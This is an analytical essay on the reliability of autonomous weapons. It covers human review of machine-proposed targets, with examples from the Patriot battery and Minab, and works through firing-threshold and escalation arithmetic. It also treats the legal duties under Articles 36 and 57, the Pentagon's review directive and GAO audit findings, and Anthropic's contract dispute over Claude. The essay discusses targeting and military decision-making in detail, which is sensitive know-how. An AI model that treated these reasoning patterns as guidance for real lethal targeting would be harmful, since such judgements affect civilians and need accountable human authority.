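Training is the remedy with the most support, but its content matters. The Patriot crews were fully trained, but their training taught them to trust the system. Hawley criticises the "rote drills" that taught them procedures but gave them little practice in doubting a classification. The army has since added situations like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews how to query the computer's classifications, but he reports that similar errors still occur in tests, especially when events depart from the script. The nine-country experiment suggests that a short introduction to AI could do harm if it gives people who know nothing about AI only a little knowledge.

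An army could train and test reviewers by planting false targets among the real proposals and removing any that the reviewers approved. The test would need many false targets, because a reviewer who catches eight out of ten might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Catching 80 out of 100 would narrow that range to about 71% to 87%. Planted errors would also make the machine look imperfect, which should help reviewers stay alert if Lyell and Coiera's finding holds for soldiers.

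People who learn the job beside the machine may also learn its mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it, and even extended the bias to ambiguous cases. A reviewer who has learned from the software what a target looks like may therefore be a poor check on it.

Displaying the machine's uncertainty could plausibly help supervisors, but there has been little testing of the idea. The robot in Holbrook's experiment warned people that it was fallible, and most of them still deferred to it when it disagreed with them. A specific figure for each target might do more than a general warning. But a display can only show uncertainty that the system has computed. A recogniser's score can stay high when its accuracy falls sharply, and the reviewers at Minab were confident because the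 record contained no sign of doubt. Showing the date of the last photograph might help more.

A forced delay helps only if new information arrives during the wait. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would soon have stopped classifying it as a missile. The F/A-18 was shot down despite a rule meant to provide a second look. The rule failed because the officer's order had an effect he didn't intend, so a delay also needs controls that make it obvious which action will fire the weapon.

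A second reviewer helps only to the extent that their information is independent of the first reviewer's. In the example of 200 targets with ten errors, two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would leave 0.4 errors on average. But if five of the ten errors come from an outdated database that both reviewers use, and neither can see them, one reviewer would leave six errors on average and two would leave 5.2. The second reviewer would therefore remove less than one error. This resembles what officials say happened at Minab, where several specialists passed on the same mistake.

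People can share a mistake even when no software is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was close, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and two soldiers on his own side were wounded. Ramos wants people to keep the decision to fire in ground combat, but he accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

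After Minab, the Americans turned to that kind of software. Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. No public evidence yet shows how many errors these checks catch. They could work well if they draw on sources other than the original database, but they could also become another machine that reviewers trust whenever it raises no warning.

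### When waiting costs lives

Defenders of automation reply that this caution would be fatal in missile defence. Patriot's record in 2003 supports them. The Defense Science Board counted eight of its nine engagements with ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Despite his criticism, Hawley agrees that operators could be overwhelmed if many missiles arrived at once, and that a crew that trusts the system too little may keep it from working as intended.

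He also describes how commanders overcorrected. After the second shooting, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

How much delay is acceptable depends on how many deaths the extra human check prevents and how many missiles it makes the crew miss. Suppose that each of nine missiles would kill 20 people if it got through, and that the check would prevent the three deaths from friendly fire. If the check makes the crew miss one missile in three, 60 people die to save three. If it makes them miss one in 100, fewer than two die on average. The check saves lives overall as long as it makes the crew miss fewer than one missile in 60. A crew under heavy attack would quickly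 exceed that limit, but a crew that sees a single doubtful track on a quiet night might not.

Heavy attacks also make friendly fire more likely. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said the cause was under investigation, so the incident can't be used as evidence for or against automation.

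A sensible compromise is to let the machine fire at ballistic missiles and require a person to approve shots at everything else. Ballistic missiles leave the least time to decide, while slower aircraft leave more and are far more likely to be friendly. This rule wouldn't have changed who made the decision about the Tornado, because a person already made it. It also wouldn't have saved the F/A-18, because the computer had reported a ballistic missile.

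## Is a machine's wrong decision to fire worse than a soldier's?

A wrongful shot does the same harm to its victim whether a soldier or a machine fired it. Machines may make such mistakes less often than frightened or angry people do. But it may be harder to say who is responsible for a machine's mistake, and a single defect can make a whole fleet fire wrongly on the same day. Which is worse therefore depends on the mission, and on whether an army worries more about the average harm from wrongful shots or the worst case.

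### Why a machine might err less

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued for years that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects such machines to behave more ethically than humans, but not perfectly. His first reason is that a robot needn't protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether someone is a threat may shoot because waiting could get him killed, while a robot can wait and risk being destroyed.

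The firing threshold from the first section, F/(F + M), shows how much this could matter. F is the harm from a wrongful hit, and M is the harm from sparing a real target. Suppose killing a civilian counts as a harm of 1, and sparing a real attacker also counts as 1 because the attacker will kill the soldier. The soldier should then fire once he is more than 50% sure the target is an attacker. If only a robot is at risk and its loss counts as 0.1, the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 91%.

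The advantage of a robot being able to wait before firing disappears when it is guarding a platoon, because an attacker it spares may then kill people. The advantage also depends on commanders being willing to lose robots. Many commanders want autonomous weapons for their speed, and waiting to be sure before firing would give up that speed.

Another of Arkin's reasons is that robots don't feel fear, anger or a wish for revenge. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they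 would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Arkin suggests that a robot in the unit could record and report such acts, and that its presence might deter them.

He also hopes that machines can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already believe. His example is the crew of the Vincennes, who shot down an airliner even though their computer's data were largely correct.

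This is strong evidence that soldiers often fall short, but it doesn't show that machines would do better. The 10% figure covers only hitting, kicking and needless damage to property, so nobody can compare it with a recogniser's false alarm rate. Being calm doesn't stop a machine from misclassifying a target, as the Patriot computer did with the Tornado. A commander may also want revenge, even if the robot can't. Arkin lists ethnic cleansing and collective punishment among the reasons why people kill civilians in war. A soldier may refuse to take part in such killing, but a robot will attack whatever fits its target list unless somebody has given it the ability to refuse. Arkin acknowledges the objection that armies may be reluctant to do so.

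Arkin's claims are more modest than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he expects robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations where they work alongside people. He supports a moratorium on deployment until the robots meet international standards, but considers a ban premature. He thinks armies might have a moral duty to use robots if they turn out to spare more civilians. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), he wrote that battlefield use of "ethical autonomy" was probably a decade or two away.

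### Telling a fighter from a civilian

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to direct attacks only at military targets. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, then a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, argued that robots lacked three things they would need to do this. He thought their sensors could detect a human being but reveal little more about the person. Programmers had no definition of a civilian to turn into code, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also lacked the common sense to interpret a scene.

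Sharkey also criticised Arkin's proposed solution, a program called an ethical governor. The governor blocks any attack that breaks a rule drawn from the law of war or the rules of engagement, and it allows an attack only if a human commander has given an order that requires it. Sharkey objected that the governor depends on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. Like the runtime monitor described earlier, it can't identify objects itself, so a rule against attacking hospitals works only if something else has recognised the hospital.

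Advances in neural networks have weakened part of Sharkey's argument, because a network can learn from labelled pictures instead of a written definition of a civilian. But labelled pictures help only if the difference is visible. Ray Ramos, the former platoon leader whose men shot at their own side, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. If all four look the same to the camera, more training won't help the network tell them apart. A soldier couldn't tell from one photograph either, but a soldier on the spot can shout, move to see better, or ask someone who lives there. Ramos therefore thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground.

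Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that critics demand more than the law does. An attacker targeting equipment mainly has to recognise an object such as a tank or a jet. If the enemy wears uniforms, the attacker has to recognise clothing, which Wood says machines can already do. He accepts that some anti-tank weapons might hit farm or construction machinery that sounds or vibrates like a tank, but argues that this only makes the weapons unlawful to use in some places. The law allows attacks that endanger civilians if the target is military, the attacker has taken feasible precautions, and the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with the military advantage.

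Wood is right about the law's structure, and his argument works well for ships at sea or an armoured column in open country. It works less well in Ukraine, even though both armies there wear uniforms. He notes that both sides have used civilian vehicles for supplies, evacuation and assaults. Cheap drones also can't recognise as much as the best machines can. According to the CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar, software trained on the analogue cameras common in Ukraine couldn't tell a soldier from a civilian.

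The attacker also has to judge whether the military gain justifies the expected harm to civilians. For Sharkey, the easy version of this problem is choosing a munition that limits the damage, which software already helps with. In his example, the right software might mean that a strike near a school kills 50 of its 200 children instead of all of them. The hard version is deciding whether to strike at all. A commander can make that decision before launch, as Wood would want, but it remains sound only while the facts stay roughly the same. They probably will if a missile arrives in two minutes, but if a munition circles for hours, a market may open beside the target in that time.

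### Surrender and the wounded

Attackers must also spare enemies who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, worried that machines would struggle to recognise surrender because its signs depend on context. Wood answers that the law protects a fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the attacker doesn't have to guess at unexpressed intentions. Soldiers signal surrender by dropping their weapons and raising their hands, or by showing a white flag. Machines can learn to recognise such signals, and some South Korean sentry guns reportedly do so already.

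But a man can surrender only to a weapon that he knows is there. If a drone dives from behind at 30 metres per second, he may have no time to turn round. Enemy soldiers who discover that raised hands stop the drone could also exploit this by walking forward with their hands up and their rifles on their backs. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a war crime, and the law doesn't protect someone who keeps fighting under a white flag, but the machine would have to detect the pretence.

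Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise. Wood points out that the pilot of a fast jet firing on a trench can't see who is wounded either, and that attackers are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman in the same trench can see and hear more, so he is held to a higher standard.

This seems to reward armies for buying weapons with poor sensors, since an attacker who sees less is responsible for less. Wood tries to close this loophole by arguing that a weapon's limits are no excuse, and that they show commanders where they may not use it. A weapon that was sure to kill everyone, including people who had stopped fighting, would be illegal. An autonomous weapon must therefore be able to recognise such people, or its users must restrict it, for example to a single strike that can't hit the same people twice. A drone that explodes on its first target meets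 this condition more easily than a robot with a machine gun.

### Who answers for a wrongful attack?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the most influential argument about blame in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asked whom we should hold responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that we would call a war crime if a person had done it. He argued that it seems unfair to blame the designers, because they built the machine to make its own choices and could not foresee this one. The commander sent it out but didn't control what it chose to attack. The machine can't deserve punishment in any meaningful sense. Sparrow concluded that if war is just only when someone can answer for wrongful killing, and nobody can fairly answer for this one, then it is wrong to use such weapons.

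Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that a machine is a tool, because it can cause harm but can't be blamed for it, and that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for what tools do. Arkin agrees that a human must always bear responsibility, and names scientists, industrialists, policymakers, commanders and soldiers as candidates. Sharkey sees the length of such lists as the problem, because the commander can blame the programmer, the programmer can blame the manufacturer, and all of them can say that the enemy tampered with the device.

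Sparrow's argument is strongest against a machine that forms its own reasons for acting. Today's recognisers compare a score with a threshold that a person set, so they are much closer to Schieman's tools. But an attack can still go wrong when everyone has behaved reasonably. If officials approve a drone with a wrongful-attack rate of 1 in 1,000, engineers train it properly, a commander launches it in a permitted area, and it kills a family, it is hard to say who is guilty of what.

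The same thing can happen with soldiers, because the law doesn't condemn someone who makes an honest and reasonable mistake. With the drone, however, the officials knew roughly how many such mistakes to expect. If the army makes 30,000 attacks with it, the officials have accepted about 30 wrongful ones. It may be fairer to hold them answerable for that number, which they would have to put in writing, than to look for the person who caused each death.

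Having a person in charge can make responsibility clearer, but it doesn't always. Ramos told his commander at once that the order to fire had been his decision and his responsibility. At Minab, people reviewed the target at several stages, but outsiders still can't say who should be held responsible for the attack on the school.

Even if Sparrow is right, it doesn't follow that more people would die. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians and machines five, but nobody could be punished for the five. Insisting on soldiers would then mean five more deaths so that someone could be punished. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Sharkey quotes, warn that too much devotion to individual criminal liability could block machines that reduce harm. Sharkey answers that accountability makes armies obey the law, so more civilians could be in danger without it. The two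 sides disagree about whether the number would stay at five over time, since an army has less reason to keep it that low if nobody expects punishment.

Sparrow later shifted his emphasis to respect. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he examined the case for letting machines choose targets in restricted settings, then objected that such weapons fail to respect the enemy as a human being. A reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that this difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Artillery is a difficult case for Sparrow because a gunner who shells a trench usually doesn't know whom he is killing. If a death is disrespectful because nobody considered the victim as an individual, much of modern warfare is disrespectful too. Some people will accept that conclusion, but it gives them no reason to object to machines in particular.

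### Judging the weapon together with its users

Much of the disagreement is about whether to blame the weapon or the people who use it. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that asking whether a weapon is reliable makes sense only for a particular task and a particular user. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a laboratory, but a trained marine who keeps the sand out may get better results in the desert than a beginner gets in the laboratory.

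Wood applies the same idea to missiles that home on radio signals. They generally head for the strongest source they detect and can't distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a crew launches one where both are present and it hits the civilian transmitter, Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour caused by negligent people. Sharkey uses nearly the same example to condemn the Harpy, which can't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school. They agree about how such weapons behave, but Sharkey concludes that we should ban them, and Wood that we should not use them near schools.

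The road example from the first section supports Wood. The recogniser's alarms were right about 32% of the time on a road with few enemy vehicles and 98% of the time over an armoured column. A commander who uses the weapon only against armoured columns therefore makes it far more reliable without changing its software. Wood's argument refutes the claim that a weapon that errs in a town must be unreliable everywhere.

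This argument is a weaker reply to the critics when the weapon operates away from its user. The marine is present at every shot and can clear a jam, but the crew of an autonomous drone has to apply all its skill before launch, based on a forecast of what the drone will meet. The crew must also know the weapon's limits. A radar-hunting missile's limits can be stated in one sentence, but nobody may know that a target-recognition system responds to snow until it attacks a tractor. Wood replies that even systems whose inner workings we can't see may be reliable, and gives the example of combat dogs. But a handler learns to predict a dog by working with it for months, whereas a software update can change a weapon's behaviour overnight.

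Wood's standard also requires more testing because it takes users into account. The earlier example of ten conditions already required 30,000 clean trials, and covering three levels of crew training as well would take 90,000. Taking users into account also partly answers Sparrow, because if testers have told a commander where the weapon goes wrong and he uses it there anyway, he is clearly to blame.

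### One hundred mistakes at once

Suppose an army sends 100 soldiers on an operation, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly attacking someone. On average, they make one error. If it instead sends 100 copies of a machine, there may be a 1% chance that they all share a hidden defect which the conditions that day will trigger. In that case all 100 machines attack wrongly, and otherwise none do, so the average is still one error.

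| | 100 independent soldiers | 100 machines sharing one possible defect |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no errors | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of 100 | Practically zero | 1% |

The soldiers will probably make at least one mistake, and the machines will probably make none. But all 100 machines could attack together, which would be a common-cause failure. An army that wants to avoid any error should therefore prefer the machines, while one that can survive a few errors, but not a massacre or an attack on a whole allied battalion, should prefer the soldiers.

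Soldiers' errors aren't fully independent either, because soldiers may act on the same false report, as Ramos's men did, or the same unlawful order. The Surgeon General's report linked ethical violations to combat experience, especially the loss of a team member, so misconduct probably clusters in units that have just suffered casualties. But soldiers' errors still tend to be less uniform than those of identical machines, because some soldiers will hesitate.

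Identical machines also have an advantage over soldiers. If the first machine to fire reveals the defect, engineers can ground the other 99, whereas a commander who discovers one soldier's bad judgement can't remove it from the whole army. If the army launches the machines in groups of ten and checks each group's results before sending the next, the worst case falls from 100 wrongful attacks to ten, and the average from one to 0.1.

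This works only if someone can see what the first group did in time to stop the second. Engineers call a system tightly coupled when each step follows the last so quickly or automatically that nobody can intervene. Ten drones that report back before the next ten leave are loosely coupled, while a hundred that arrive together with their radios jammed are tightly coupled. The Patriot battery whose launcher fired as soon as an officer ordered it to ready was also tightly coupled. Militaries often want tight coupling because an attack that arrives all at once is harder to stop.

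Swarms could make the problem worse. Wood and colleagues warn that a swarm's way of reaching a decision may be so alien that people can't supervise it at the time or work out afterwards how to correct it. Using a few different recognisers, trained on different pictures, would reduce the risk of one shared defect, but would require more testing and complicate supply.

### When two automated forces meet

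The consequences of a wrongful shot also depend on how the other side reacts. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article by scholars at Georgetown University and the University of Iowa, warns that competing systems could attack and counterattack too quickly for people to control. It quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who fear that small accidents could become catastrophic "before humans have time to intervene".

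A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose side A's weapons automatically answer each strike with *a* strikes, and side B's answer each strike with *b*. After both sides have replied once, the number of strikes has been multiplied by *a* × *b*.

- If *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, the product is 0.75. Each cycle is smaller than the last and the exchange dies out.
- If *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1, the product is 1.5. With ten seconds per cycle, one mistaken strike leads to about 11 strikes per cycle after a minute.

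Leaders who need ten minutes to learn what happened would probably find that the weapons had already run out of ammunition. In the second case, the fighting grows even though side B only returns what it receives, which most people would call restraint. A government cannot make the exchange safe by choosing a moderate reply, because the outcome also depends on a number in the other side's software. It could make the exchange safe by setting its automatic reply to zero, so that a person must approve every counterattack, but it might then lose weapons while that person decides.

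People escalate too, sometimes from the fear and anger that Arkin wants to remove. A machine that follows a fixed limit won't exceed it, as a soldier might after a friend's death. The danger comes from combining automatic responses with high speed. A programmer can build in a pause more easily than a general can calm an angry regiment, but armies may not accept the pause, since a side that expects to lose by waiting will be tempted to remove it.

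Misunderstanding is another risk. *Just preparation for war* points out that even when a weapon works as its makers intended, the other side may not know whether its behaviour reflects a human decision. Suppose a patrol drone fires on a foreign ship during a crisis and the drone's government blames a software failure. This may be true, but the foreign government can't check the code and knows that an attacker would give the same excuse. If it assumes the shot was deliberate to protect itself, the software error has the same effect as a deliberate attack. A government whose pilot fired by mistake would also struggle to be believed, though it could at least question him and put him on trial.

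Rivalry between states can make a weapon's errors more likely even before it is used. A weapon's exterior doesn't show what its software can do, and the software changes quickly, so governments may assume that their rivals are ahead. According to *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, this could lead them to field weapons without proper testing. The article recommends that states exchange information about how they test and avoid boasting of a decisive advantage. It bases this on reasoning about how states behave. Armies have little experience of automated forces fighting each other, so there is little evidence to check it against.

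### Is it safer to lose a machine than a crew?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that machines make escalation less likely. When a crewed aircraft is shot down, its government has dead or captured airmen and a public that wants a response. Leaders who lose a drone have lost only some money, so they can accept the loss and give diplomacy a few days. The same reasoning favours sending a machine on a dangerous patrol, where a frightened crew might fire first.

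This is plausible for any single incident, but less serious losses may also lead to more incidents. Governments may send drones where they wouldn't risk a pilot, and their opponents may shoot at drones more readily. Suppose that losing a crewed aircraft leads to retaliation half the time and losing a drone only a tenth of the time. Drones then reduce the number of retaliations as long as opponents shoot down fewer than five times as many drones as they would crewed aircraft. By the same logic, autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for going to war, which Arkin lists among the objections to them.

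The argument also applies only to machines that are shot at. If an autonomous drone wrongly sinks a patrol boat and kills its crew, the other side has as much reason to retaliate as if a pilot had sunk it.

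## Who decides that an autonomous weapon is reliable enough to use?

The government that wants an autonomous weapon also decides whether it is reliable enough to use. International law sets out what governments should check, but it sets no maximum rate of wrongful attacks and gives no outside body the power to inspect a weapon or its test results. In the United States, a few senior Pentagon officials decide.

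### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine, before the weapon enters service, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers ask, for example, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a particular military target and whether it causes needless suffering. The United States never joined the protocol, but its own directives also require a legal review.

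An autonomous weapon will often be lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others. If a weapon used the recogniser from the road example in the first section, for instance, reviewers could approve it for use against armoured columns but forbid it on roads with few enemy vehicles. A good review therefore lists the conditions under which the weapon may be used, and the reliability of those conditions depends on the quality of the test results.

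Article 36 doesn't specify how many trials are enough or how much a weapon can change before it counts as new, and states don't have to publish their reviews. If engineers retrain a recogniser every week, lawyers can't repeat a full review each time. They could agree in advance on a fixed set of tests and limits, and treat each new version that passes as covered by the original approval. But a new version might make a new kind of mistake that the tests don't check for.

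### What must an attacker verify?

A weapon that has passed its review can still be used unlawfully. Article 57 of the same protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into four parts:

- gathering information about the object and its surroundings;
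- assessing how reliable that information is;
- deciding whether the object is legally a military objective;
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other three steps were about.

Suppose a munition searches for rocket launchers. Before launch, an operator can study pictures of the area, read the munition's test results, and establish that rocket launchers are military objectives. But as Sari points out, none of this shows whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The duty applies to the particular object, and the operator doesn't yet know which object that will be, so Sari concludes that nobody can complete it when activating the weapon.

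According to Sari, the Red Cross suggests that the operator must finish verifying the target before launch. Under that reading, a weapon that searches for a whole category of targets would probably be unlawful. If Sari is right, the munition has to perform part of the check itself, so its error rate affects whether using it is lawful. The legal duty still falls on people, so a commander would need good evidence that the munition can tell launchers from lorries before relying on it.

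How sure an attacker has to be depends on the country. Sari reports that under the British military manual an attacker must spare a target only if there is "substantial doubt" about it, while Norway's manual requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". He thinks the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the risk posed by misidentification, rather than be fixed. The formula in the first section sets the firing threshold in much the same way, and its example of 90% is far stricter than the Norwegian standard.

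A human commander can apply a flexible standard by weighing the circumstances of each attack, but engineers have to give the software a numerical threshold. The expert manuals that Sari cites don't provide one, so whoever chooses it is making a legal judgement as well as a moral one.

The duty also continues until the attack begins. The Danish and Norwegian manuals say explicitly that placing a target on an approved list isn't enough, because the intelligence behind it must stay current. The outdated database entry for the school at Minab shows the danger of relying on old intelligence.

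### Making a flawed weapon lawful to use

An army can sometimes lawfully use a weapon that makes serious mistakes. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a munition that correctly identifies 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. He suggests launching it only at night, when the buses should be empty, and programming it to stay at least 500 feet from every school, where the buses are usually parked.

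Suppose these munitions would come across 50 buses during a campaign if used by day, but only two if used at night and kept away from schools. With the same recogniser, the expected number of buses hit falls from five to 0.2, and any that are hit will probably be empty.

Launching the munition at night works because the testers discovered the problem with buses and buses keep regular hours. It wouldn't help if the munition also mistook ambulances for armoured vehicles, and if nobody had tested it on ambulances, the commander wouldn't know they needed protection. Trumbull acknowledges that such restrictions are possible only if designers build them into the weapon and the army trains its operators to use them.

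### The Pentagon's two reviews

The Pentagon adds two reviews of its own. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

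These officials must check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or ask an operator before continuing. They also check that the design reduces the likelihood and consequences of failure, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that testing covers realistic conditions, including enemy interference.

The directive requires reliability "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended attack. This is sensible, but the directive gives no figures. Two groups of officials could reach different decisions from the same test results, and the public couldn't tell whether officials had accepted one wrongful attack in 100 or one in 10,000.

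Some weapons don't need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks on equipment such as incoming missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

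The exemption for defensive guns reflects how little time their crews have to react, and such guns have been in use for decades. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is easier to exploit. A drone that steers itself to a target chosen by a pilot needs no senior review, and its manufacturer could later add software that chooses targets. The new version should go through both reviews, but it would look the same from the outside, so somebody inside the programme has to recognise that the update has changed the drone's legal category.

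Sari still cited the January 2023 text of the directive in the summer of 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon changed the directive afterward.

### What the auditors found

On 14 October 2026, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published a rare look at how the Pentagon oversees its AI projects. The GAO surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the ten included weapons and software that identify targets automatically, process surveillance or help with tactical decisions.

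The GAO compared them with the department's six responsible-AI tenets, which mainly call for oversight, verification, monitoring and cooperation with allies. The table also includes staffing figures and the GAO's count of unfinished tasks from Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

| What the GAO counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects with identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
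| Projects whose requirements did not align with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Posts filled in the Responsible AI Division, February 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan still incomplete, April 2026 | 29 of 64 |

The four projects with requirements that don't match the tenets are more worrying than the six with identified risks. Engineers build and test a weapon to meet its requirements, so if nobody requires monitoring, for example, the contractor has little reason to provide it. The six with identified risks are not necessarily the worst, because a review is meant to find risks and a team that reports none may not have looked hard.

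The GAO's survey can't show how common these problems are. Even if the GAO had picked its ten projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and a majority had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. A project team can therefore ignore them without breaking a rule, but an autonomous weapon must still meet the requirements of Directive 3000.09.

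The staffing figures are stronger evidence, because they cover the whole division. Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. The council where the department's components share solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four components said closer collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period. The department agreed to address the staffing needs and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

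The Pentagon also shrank its operational test office in 2025. Congress created that office in the 1980s so that people other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it works in realistic conditions. The cut leaves fewer people independent enough to say that a test was too easy, just as weapons are arriving that need far more testing than a gun or a shell. It doesn't necessarily mean that any particular weapon has been tested less well, since each military service has its own testers.

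### Is delay also a risk?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thinks the Pentagon's procedures are too slow. In a speech in January 2026, he complained of committees that take months or years, and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This is a serious argument, because soldiers die while they wait for better weapons, and an enemy who updates his drones every few weeks will keep doing so during a long American review.

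Suppose a new drone would save two soldiers a week, and proper testing would take ten weeks. Twenty soldiers would die because of the delay. But suppose the drone also has a one in 10 chance of a defect that testing would catch, and that would otherwise kill 300 people before anyone corrected it. Testing would then prevent 30 deaths on average, more than the 20 caused by the delay, so the army should test first. If the chance of such a defect is below one in 15, the army should send the drone now. Hegseth's argument is therefore right for some weapons and wrong for others, and officials can tell which only by estimating these numbers for each weapon.

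Hegseth wants to move fast on his largest project, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. He announced the plan on 30 September 2026, and a team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

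The new command needs approval from Congress. According to the team's memo of 30 November, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if no legislation comes. None of the deadlines Vincent lists is about testing, but she was describing a one-page memo, and the command's detailed plans may include testing.

A single command could make autonomous weapons safer by collecting fault reports from every service, so that the army learns about defects the navy finds. It could also make them less safe if the commander's success depends on how many drones reach the troops and the same commander decides when they are ready. Speed and testing also conflict less than Hegseth's speech suggests, because finding a fault in a prototype can save months of repairs to a finished fleet. In December 2025, the GAO made 13 recommendations for better testing, partly to help troops get weapons faster, according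 to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude, which ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company wanted its Pentagon contracts to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and said that fully autonomous ones might become critical for national defence. But he wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He also said that without proper oversight such weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary safeguards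 didn't exist yet. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Department of War on making the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

According to Amodei, the department would only do business with AI companies that allowed "any lawful use". It threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry, to force it to remove the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They are less contradictory than he suggests, since a military that depends on a product might see its supplier as a risk if the supplier can restrict that product.

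Hegseth then announced that he was directing the department to apply the label. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the label would be legally unsound and that it would challenge any such designation in court. It also said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

The department has a reasonable case that it should decide. It has legal reviews, testers and officials who answer to an elected government, while a company's executives answer to its owners. If every supplier could set its own rules on the use of force, commanders might discover during a war that they were not allowed to use part of a weapon. Yet a manufacturer's warning about its own product is also evidence, especially when the manufacturer loses business by giving it. An army that overrules such a warning should at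 least have test results that justify doing so.

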